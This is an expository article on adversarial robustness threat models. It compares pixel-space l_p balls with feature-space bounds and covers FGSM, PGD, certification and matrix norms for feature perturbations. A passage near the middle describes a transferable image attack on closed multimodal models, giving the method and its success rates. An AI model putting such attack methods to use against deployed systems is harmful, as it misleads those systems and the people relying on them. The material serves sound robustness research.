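# Bounding adversarial perturbations by feature norms instead of pixel norms

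## What an adversarial threat model specifies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two images, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the altered one a gibbon, according to the picture's caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

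Adversarial perturbations can fool speech recognition models as well as image models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack in which Carlini and Wagner produced audio that was very similar to an existing recording but that the model transcribed as any text they chose.

Whether a model resists attack depends on what the attacker may do, which a threat model specifies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as when a malware author wants a malicious file classified as benign. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model including its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Pixel bounds and feature bounds limit the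 attacker's capabilities differently, so the goal and knowledge can stay fixed, with a white-box attacker who wants any wrong label.

A threat model usually specifies the attacker's capability with a distance $D$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. The attacker may replace an input $x$ with any $x'$ for which $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Fixing both $D$ and $\varepsilon$ makes a robustness claim testable and makes clear which attacks would refute it. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes of size 1.5, an attack that needs a change of size 2 reveals something about the model but does not refute the claim.

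### Features and norms

We can split a neural network classifier $f$ between any two consecutive layers and write it as $f = g \circ \varphi$. The first part, $\varphi$, turns the input $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$, and the head $g$ turns those features into a label.

For an image, the features are the activations of an inner layer, typically a stack of grids with one grid per channel. For a sentence, the simplest features are word embeddings. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, so a sentence of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix with $n$ columns (Fu and Wang, 2026, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*). For a recording, a pretrained encoder such as *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) turns the raw waveform into a sequence of vectors. *Bridging Self-Supervised Learning and Speech Enhancement*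 (2026) uses the base version of that encoder, which produces a 768-number vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so ten seconds of speech become a matrix of roughly 500 by 768.

Measuring a change takes a norm. For a change $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ the three common ones are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

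The change $(3, -4, 0)$ has $l_1$ norm 7, $l_2$ norm 5 and $l_\infty$ norm 4. All the changes with norm at most $\varepsilon$ form a ball, and the balls for different norms differ a good deal in high dimension. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. An $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows all of them to change by 8/255 at once, which gives an $l_2$ norm of about 1.74. The usual $l_2$ limit on the same images is 0.5. When the features form a matrix, the $l_2$ norm of all its entries is called the Frobenius norm.

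### Attacks and adversarial training

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where $y$ is the correct label. An attacker leaves $\theta$ fixed and looks for a permitted $\delta$ that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ large.

The cheapest method pretends that the loss is linear near $x$. Let $v = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i v_i \delta_i$, and under an $l_\infty$ limit the sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $v_i$:

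$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(v).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda. (Under an $l_2$ limit, the same reasoning gives $\delta = \varepsilon v / \lVert v\rVert_2$.) FGSM raises the loss by approximately $\varepsilon \lVert v\rVert_1$, a sum over all the coordinates, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

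Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an $l_\infty$ ball, projecting means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For an $l_2$ ball, it means scaling the perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points, because the loss has many local peaks and a single run may stop at a low one.

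Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The local maxima of the loss that they found were far apart but had very similar values. They took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that there could be isolated higher maxima that PGD never finds.

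The same paper gives adversarial training the form it still has. With $S$ for the set of permitted changes, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer attacks each batch with PGD and then updates $\theta$ on the attacked inputs. Even the one-step attack helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, and its error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained model depends on the choice of $S$.

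### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

The standard score is robust accuracy, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines as the percentage of all test points that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Points that the model gets wrong before any attack also lower the score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the figures for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under the $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255. On average, they classify 87.5% of images correctly when clean and 53.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

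These robust accuracies are upper bounds on the true values, because every point AutoAttack breaks is vulnerable, but a better attack may break some of the points it missed. Even two strong attacks can each miss points that the other breaks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two methods, GRS and sAA, that may alter only a few pixels of an image. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 points that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. The field has seen worse failures. NIST lists one study that evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen published defences.

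*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a certificate as a proof that the prediction for a given input $x$ stays the same for every $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. Unlike a failed search for a counterexample, a certificate shows that none exists. For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. If the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ decides the label, then no change with $l_\infty$ norm below $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w\rVert_1$ can flip it. Deep networks need conservative approximations, so a certificate may fail to cover an input that is in fact safe. A certificate also applies only to a specified set of perturbations, so it may guarantee nothing under another threat model.

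### Where the attacker acts and where the change is measured

When the model is split into $\varphi$ and $g$, a threat model must specify which object the attacker alters and in which space the size of the alteration is measured. The panda example does not distinguish these two choices. Three combinations are in use.

(a) *Pixel-space bound.* The attacker changes the input, and the limit applies to the input: the head receives $\varphi(x + \delta)$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. (For sound, read samples of the waveform in place of pixels.)

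(b) In *direct feature perturbation*, the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the features, with $\lVert\eta\rVert \le \varepsilon$, so the head receives $\varphi(x) + \eta$. An input that produces these features need not exist.

(c) Under a *feature-distance bound*, the attacker can change the input $x$ to any input $x'$ whose features satisfy $\lVert\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$. The head then receives $\varphi(x')$.

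*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) writes the contrast between changing the input and changing the features in this form, with a linear head. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) adopts the feature-distance bound for images, using LPIPS, which compares a network's normalized activations. In that paper, $\varphi$ may come from the classifier under attack or from a separate network used only to measure distance.

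A toy classifier shows how much the three can differ. Its input is two numbers, its features are $\varphi(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1, 4x_1)$, and its head computes the score $2u_1 - u_2 - 1$ from features $(u_1, u_2)$. The classifier outputs "yes" if the score is positive. The input $x = (1, 0)$ has features $(3, 4)$ and a score of 1, so the output is "yes". Under each rule, the attacker has a radius of 1 in the $l_2$ norm.

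| Threat model | What the attacker may choose | Lowest score within reach | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space bound | any input within distance 1 of (1, 0) | −1, at the input (0, 0) | flips |
| Direct feature perturbation | any features within distance 1 of (3, 4) | about −1.24 | flips |
| Feature-distance bound | any input with $x_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and any $x_2$ at all | 0.6 | holds |

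The pixel-space attacker succeeds with the input $(0, 0)$. The feature-distance bound forbids this input because its features lie at distance 5 from the original ones. The same bound permits $(1, 1000)$, which is very far from the original input, because this $\varphi$ does not depend on $x_2$. The attacker who perturbs features directly can pick $(2.2, 4.6)$, at distance exactly 1 from $(3, 4)$, and the score drops to −1.2. But every real input gives features in the ratio 3 to 4, so no input can produce the features on which the model fails.

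Any input that a feature-distance bound permits has features that a direct feature perturbation of the same norm and radius could reach. A model that withstands every direct feature perturbation of radius 1 therefore withstands every input within feature distance 1, but the toy classifier shows that the converse fails. Pixel radii have no such fixed relation to feature radii because the two measure different quantities. With a pixel radius of 0.2 instead of 1, the pixel-space attacker in the example cannot get below 0.6 either.

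When the limit is on features, the choice of $\varphi$ also becomes part of the threat model. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that give the same output on every input but represent their features in different coordinates, $\varphi$ in one and $Q^{-1}\varphi$ in the other, for some invertible matrix $Q$. A change to the input affects both outputs identically. But if the first network has a linear head with weights $w$, adding the same $\eta$ to the features of each changes the output by $w \cdot \eta$ in the first and by $w \cdot Q\eta$ in the second, which may be zero or have the opposite sign. If $Q$ changes lengths, a feature radius of 1 also allows different perturbations in the two networks.

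A pixel bound means the same thing for every model that takes the same images, but a feature bound depends on the network and layer, so a threat model that uses one has to specify both. In one experiment, ten copies of an image classifier were trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Perturbations of the raw pixels fooled copies they had not been built for almost as often as the ones they had, while perturbations of an inner layer mostly failed on the other copies.

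The literature uses "feature-space" both for perturbing features directly and for attacks that submit a real input. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses it for direct perturbation, shifting a text's representation and training the classifier on the result. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) use it for an attack that an outsider could carry out. They search for a harmful change of style among the activations of an inner layer, then use a trained decoder to turn those activations back into a picture, because an attacker has no access to the features of a running model. The classifier receives an image, so their attack is closest to the feature-distance bound. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) groups both kinds of method under "latent-space attacks". From here on, an unqualified "feature-space attack"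 means direct feature perturbation, and an attack that must submit a real input but whose size is measured in features is identified by its feature-distance bound.

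## The l_p ball in pixel space

Most research on adversarial images uses the pixel-space bound. For an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker may choose any image in the set

$$B_p(x, \varepsilon) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \lVert x' - x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The allowed images form an $l_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, cut off where a pixel value would leave the range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is $p = \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value of each pixel may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. On ImageNet, which has higher-resolution photographs, the usual $l_\infty$ radius is 4/255. On MNIST, where the digits are almost pure black and white, researchers use radii up to 0.3 or 0.4. Some attacks instead limit $l_0$, the number of pixels changed, and let each of those pixels take any value.

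### How a radius depends on the norm and the image size

For any change $r$ to $d$ values,

$$\lVert r\rVert_\infty \le \lVert r\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert r\rVert_\infty,$$

and the right-hand side is exact when every value moves by the same amount. For a 32×32 colour image $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$, hence the $l_2$ norm of 1.74 for a full change of 8/255. A 224×224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d \approx 388$, so the same change to each pixel has an $l_2$ norm of about 12.2.

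An $l_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Spread over a 224×224 image, it moves each value by a third of a step, which an 8-bit file cannot record. An $l_2$ radius is therefore hard to interpret without the image size, while an $l_\infty$ radius allows the same change per pixel at any resolution.

Neither of the two usual CIFAR-10 balls, $l_\infty$ with radius 8/255 and $l_2$ with radius 0.5, contains the other. Changing every colour value by 8/255 goes well outside the $l_2$ ball, but an $l_2$ attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times the $l_\infty$ limit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, suggest comparing such balls by volume. When $d$ is large, the $l_2$ ball with the same volume as an $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$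 has a radius of about $0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this radius is 0.84, so the usual $l_2$ ball has the smaller volume.

The preference for $l_\infty$ goes back to MNIST. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes. In one pair, a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in $l_2$, but at least one pixel differs by 0.996. An $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 around either digit excludes the other and still permits changes with an $l_2$ norm of up to 8.4.

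Fawzi and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this comparison, which set an $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\eta$ against an $l_2$ ball of radius $\eta\sqrt d$. The $l_2$ ball contains the whole $l_\infty$ ball and is exponentially larger, so it naturally contains more images from other classes. They agreed that $l_\infty$ is probably the better choice for MNIST, but built a counterexample from pictures of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella in similar shades of grey. Any two of the pictures differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so an $l_\infty$ ball of that radius around one picture contains all three, while an $l_2$ ball of equal volume around it excludes the other two. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

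The choice of $p$ also affects what a perturbation looks like. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tried values from 1 to 2 and found that intermediate ones gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing the image smoothly.

### Why a small change should not matter

The argument for the ball has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person cannot see a change that stays within the ball.
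2. A change that a person cannot see leaves the true label as it was.
3. So the classifier's output should not change either.

If the ball is meant to cover every attack that a person would miss, the argument also needs the converse of the first premise, that every invisible change lies within the ball.

For photographs, the second premise is hard to dispute, because the true label is whatever people see in the picture. The converse of the first is false. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) discusses two 32×32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a classifier labelled "cat" and "truck" after a slight shift and rotation. The pictures look nearly the same to a person, but in each at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the $l_2$ distance was at least 15.83, and the $l_\infty$ distance was at least 0.87, about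 28 times the usual limit. Similarly, adding 13 to the red value of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph, on a scale of 0 to 255, makes it slightly warmer but exceeds both usual limits, with an $l_\infty$ norm of 13/255 and an $l_2$ norm of 1.63.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against $l_\infty$ attacks still fail on small rotations and translations, and argues that no single, easily defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

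Sharif and colleagues tested the first premise by asking 399 participants, recruited online, to label 25 images each. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw adversarial examples made to fool only a network, and some saw images altered by a similar amount but made to fool people as well. For the digits, a member of the team drew by hand, in a photo editor, the images meant to fool people as well. For the photographs, the researchers steered a gradient attack towards images with high or low structural similarity to the original. Structural similarity is a standard measure of perceived image quality. The table gives the average share of images that participants labelled correctly.

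| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$: 4–5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $l_2$: 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $l_\infty$: 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These radii are large. An $l_2$ distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and an $l_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. The study shows that a ball can contain both invisible changes and changes that mislead people, but it leaves open whether the ball of radius 8/255 does. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. They also suggest setting a different threshold for each image, but they had no automatic way to do this.

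### When the model should have changed its answer

If a ball contains images with a different true label, a model can also fail by giving the same answer throughout the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an input an invariance adversarial example if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original and people give it a new label but the model does not.

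Researchers tested whether bounded pixel changes could alter the digit people see in an MNIST image. Their automated attack searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of images and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

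The researchers then tested a certified model, one proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under every $l_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples but agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct after any such change, and for many of these images that label is wrong.

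More robust networks failed this way more often. On the automated examples at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. Even models trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one on these images.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance itself. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different true label, and suppose that another input with the same label as $x$ lies further away than $\varepsilon^*$. A model that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may misclassify that further input, but making it robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ forces it to ignore a real change of label. To avoid this conflict, the distance must place every input with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any input with a different label.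 With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, by giving each the label of its nearest example. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof covers any distance between inputs, including one computed from features, so a feature norm can improve on a pixel norm but cannot be expected to remove the conflict.

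The evidence is thinner on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which an $l_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which an $l_\infty$ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print and changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images of one class into another. All these radii are well above the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10 and the 4/255 used for ImageNet, so the objection is strongest against larger balls and MNIST.

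### The case for keeping the ball

The ball is useful even if it approximates human vision poorly. The permitted set is the same for every model, so two laboratories that report robust accuracy at 8/255 can compare their results. An attacker who can upload an image file can also submit any point in the ball, up to rounding to whole pixel steps, but cannot submit a direct feature perturbation.

Carlini and colleagues call the $l_p$ threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a useful exercise. Robustness within the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they consider it almost certain that a model failing within the ball will also fail under a more realistic threat model, because a real attacker usually has more freedom. An attacker who can rotate, recolour or redraw an image at will can also make a tiny change to each pixel.

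Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise treat $l_p$ robustness as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They add that the methods also work for changes that do not form a ball in pixel space. For image rotations, for example, a defender can limit the angle and apply the same tools to that parameter.

They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same". A second network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier at once, and any certificate that relied on it would then be unsound. This is a serious problem for feature-distance bounds such as those based on LPIPS, but less of one for a defender who only wants useful training examples, not a proof.

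This defence has limits. Mangal and colleagues report the complaint that the ball is both too weak, because real attackers need not stay inside it, and too strong, because it assumes complete control over the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set each pixel that a car's camera records, so they may be unable to produce an input inside the ball that makes the model fail.

Robustness inside one ball also does not carry over to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested CIFAR-10 models that others had trained for $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ robustness and let the attacker change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels freely. Under the strongest attacks, an $l_\infty$-trained transformer and an $l_2$-trained WideResNet both fell below 10% robust accuracy.

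### Current results and budgets

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for $l_p$ robustness, scores models with AutoAttack. The table gives Bunzel's July 2026 figures for the leaderboard's four tracks. The last column compares the clean accuracy of robust models with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

| Track | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Mean clean accuracy lost (points) |
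|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes. The best model on every track uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a trained network's features sparser around their means. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so the table may not include later progress.

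The conventions have not changed since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255 by default on both CIFAR datasets and describes AutoAttack as the most widely trusted test. Comparisons between papers need care. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for instance, attacks only a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

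Attacks on multimodal models, which take both images and text, often use a larger budget. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) allows an $l_\infty$ change of 16/255 on 224×224 images, and the $l_2$ norm of such a change can reach about 24. The attacker cannot see inside the target model, so they work with three open image encoders. They change a source image within this pixel budget until its features in those encoders resemble the features of a chosen target image, then submit the result to the closed model.

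The attack succeeds if GPT-4o judges that the closed model describes the altered image much as it describes the target. Over 1,000 image pairs, it succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. Versions of these models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable. The success rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14% when the attack used one open encoder instead of three, so it depends heavily on finding changes that work across several encoders. Yuan and colleagues aim for images that look the same as the originals, but a pixel limit of 16/255 does not guarantee this alone, since the cat took on the look of a shower curtain at that radius.

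### Inputs without an agreed ball

Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. A tokenizer gives each token a number, but tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated, so the difference between their numbers is meaningless. An attacker can count changed words, as in an $l_0$ limit, but inserting one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while swapping in a dozen synonyms can preserve it. Mangal and colleagues mention attacks that swap synonyms to flip a sentiment classifier's output and attacks that succeed by appending plainly visible gibberish to a chatbot's prompt.

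Tables mix units, so a single radius makes sense only after the columns are rescaled, and the result depends on the rescaling. For example, a change of 1 is small for an income in dollars but large for a number of children. Categories have no small changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that $l_0$ limits may suit binary features better than $l_\infty$ ones. They also point out that the size of the change may not matter in malware detection, because the attacker only has to keep the program's malicious behaviour intact.

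Some models never receive the raw input. A speech system, for example, may take only the vectors from a separate encoder. People don't see or hear these vectors, so we cannot ask whether a change to them is perceptible. Their values also have no fixed range, unlike pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and another encoder may produce values ten times as large for the same recording. A radius of 8/255 therefore has no particular meaning for them, and anyone bounding a change has to choose both the norm and the scale from the features themselves.

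## The Frobenius-norm ball on internal features

The simplest way to bound a change to features is to treat them all as one long vector and limit its $l_2$ norm. Let $X = \varphi(x)$ be the feature matrix of a sentence, with one row for each of its $n$ tokens and $d$ numbers in each row. An attacker who perturbs features directly adds a matrix $\eta$ of the same shape, whose Frobenius norm is

$$\lVert\eta\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \eta_{ij}^2}.$$

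The attacker may choose any $\eta$ with $\lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon$. This set is an ordinary $l_2$ ball in $nd$ dimensions. It has the same shape as the $l_2$ ball around a CIFAR-10 image, but it bounds changes to the output of $\varphi$ instead of the input, and it is not clipped to a valid range of values.

The definition works for any input that a network turns into an array of numbers. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that combine several kinds of input, such as text, audio and video, with a separate ball for each kind. A Frobenius-norm bound can also apply to a model's input instead of its features. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) puts one on the matrix of worked examples in a transformer's prompt.

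### The best first-order step

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$, a matrix of the same shape. A small perturbation $\eta$ changes the loss by approximately $\langle G, \eta\rangle = \sum_{ij} G_{ij}\eta_{ij}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\langle G, \eta\rangle \le \lVert G\rVert_F \lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_F.$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $\eta$ points in the direction of $G$ and has length $\varepsilon$, so the best first-order step is

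$$\eta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_F}.$$

This is the $l_2$ version of FGSM, applied to features. Random noise of the same size changes the loss by only about $\varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_F/\sqrt{nd}$, up or down. For 20 tokens with 768 numbers each, $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 124, so the adversarial step has roughly 124 times the effect.

For larger radii the linear approximation breaks down, and attackers use PGD:

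$$\eta_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(\eta_t + \alpha\,\frac{G_t}{\lVert G_t\rVert_F}\right), \qquad \Pi(\eta) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\eta\rVert_F}\right)\eta.$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient at $X + \eta_t$. Dividing by its norm gives every step the same length $\alpha$, however steep the loss is. The projection shrinks every entry by the same factor, so it doesn't change each token's share of the perturbation.

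### Other norms for a matrix

Rearranging the entries of $\eta$ leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged, so the bound ignores which token an entry belongs to. A per-token bound instead limits each row separately: $\lVert\eta_i\rVert_2 \le r$ for every token $i$. Fu and Wang write this as a single matrix norm, the largest of the row norms. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses a per-token bound when training language models. An attack under such a bound must also treat each token separately. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a ten-step attack on the embeddings of GPT-2, a small language model, normalizes the gradient and projects the perturbation separately for each token.

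A per-entry bound, $|\eta_{ij}| \le r$, is the $l_\infty$ ball applied to features instead of pixels. *Where to Defend?* (2026) uses it at three points in a transformer that compresses sentences and sends them over a noisy channel: after the embeddings, after the encoder, and after a further compression step that leaves 16 numbers per token.

The spectral and nuclear norms instead depend on the directions in which the tokens move. Any matrix is a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the singular value $\sigma_k \ge 0$ is the size of the term, the $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$. Each term moves the tokens along the same direction $v_k$, by amounts proportional to the entries of $u_k$. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

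Suppose two tokens each move by a distance of 1. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt2$ whichever directions they move in. If the directions are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, so the spectral norm is 1 and the nuclear norm is 2. If the directions are the same, the only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$, so the spectral and nuclear norms are both $\sqrt2$. A spectral bound is therefore stricter on movements in the same direction than on perpendicular ones, while a nuclear bound does the opposite.

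*Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) shows that the choice of norm can change what an attack looks like. Kazemi et al. bounded the nuclear norm of changes to images, and the resulting perturbations tended to blur the picture. They could also confine the blur to chosen regions by grouping the pixels.

Each norm has its own best first-order step. *Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (Kravatskiy, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2025) explains that the largest value of $\langle G, \eta\rangle$ over a norm's ball of radius 1 is another norm of $G$, called the dual norm. That paper and *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derive these steps for updating a network's weights, but the same algebra applies to attacking features, with the sign reversed. In the table, $G_i$ is row $i$ of the gradient, and $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$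 are the gradient's singular values and singular vectors.

| Bound of radius $r$ | Best first-order step | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | $r\,G/\lVert G\rVert_F$ | $r\,\lVert G\rVert_F$ |
| Per-token $l_2$ | $r\,G_i/\lVert G_i\rVert_2$ in each row | $r\sum_i \lVert G_i\rVert_2$ |
| Per-entry $l_\infty$ | $r\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$ | $r\sum_{ij} \lvert G_{ij}\rvert$ |
| Spectral | $r\sum_k u_k v_k^\top$ | $r\sum_k \sigma_k$ |
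| Nuclear | $r\,u_1 v_1^\top$ | $r\,\sigma_1$ |

The same radius allows very different perturbations under these bounds. *LionMuon* (2026) states that the largest entry of a matrix is at most its spectral norm, which is at most its Frobenius norm, which is at most its nuclear norm. At equal radius, the per-entry ball is therefore the largest of these four and the nuclear ball the smallest. A per-token bound of radius $\varepsilon$ permits a total change of $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, which grows with the length of the sentence. To fit inside the Frobenius ball of radius $\varepsilon$, a per-token ball can have radius at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, and a per-entry ball at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{nd}$.

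### A worked example

Take three tokens with two features each:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1.$$

The gradient has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, and its singular values are 0.8 and 0.6. The next table lists the largest radius at which each ball fits inside the Frobenius ball of radius 1.

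| Bound | Radius | Change to token 1 | Change to token 2 | Change to token 3 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 1 | (0.60, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.80) | 1.00 |
| Spectral | $1/\sqrt2$ | (0.71, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.71) | 0.99 |
| Per-token | $1/\sqrt3$ | (0.58, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.58) | 0.81 |
| Nuclear | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 0.80 |
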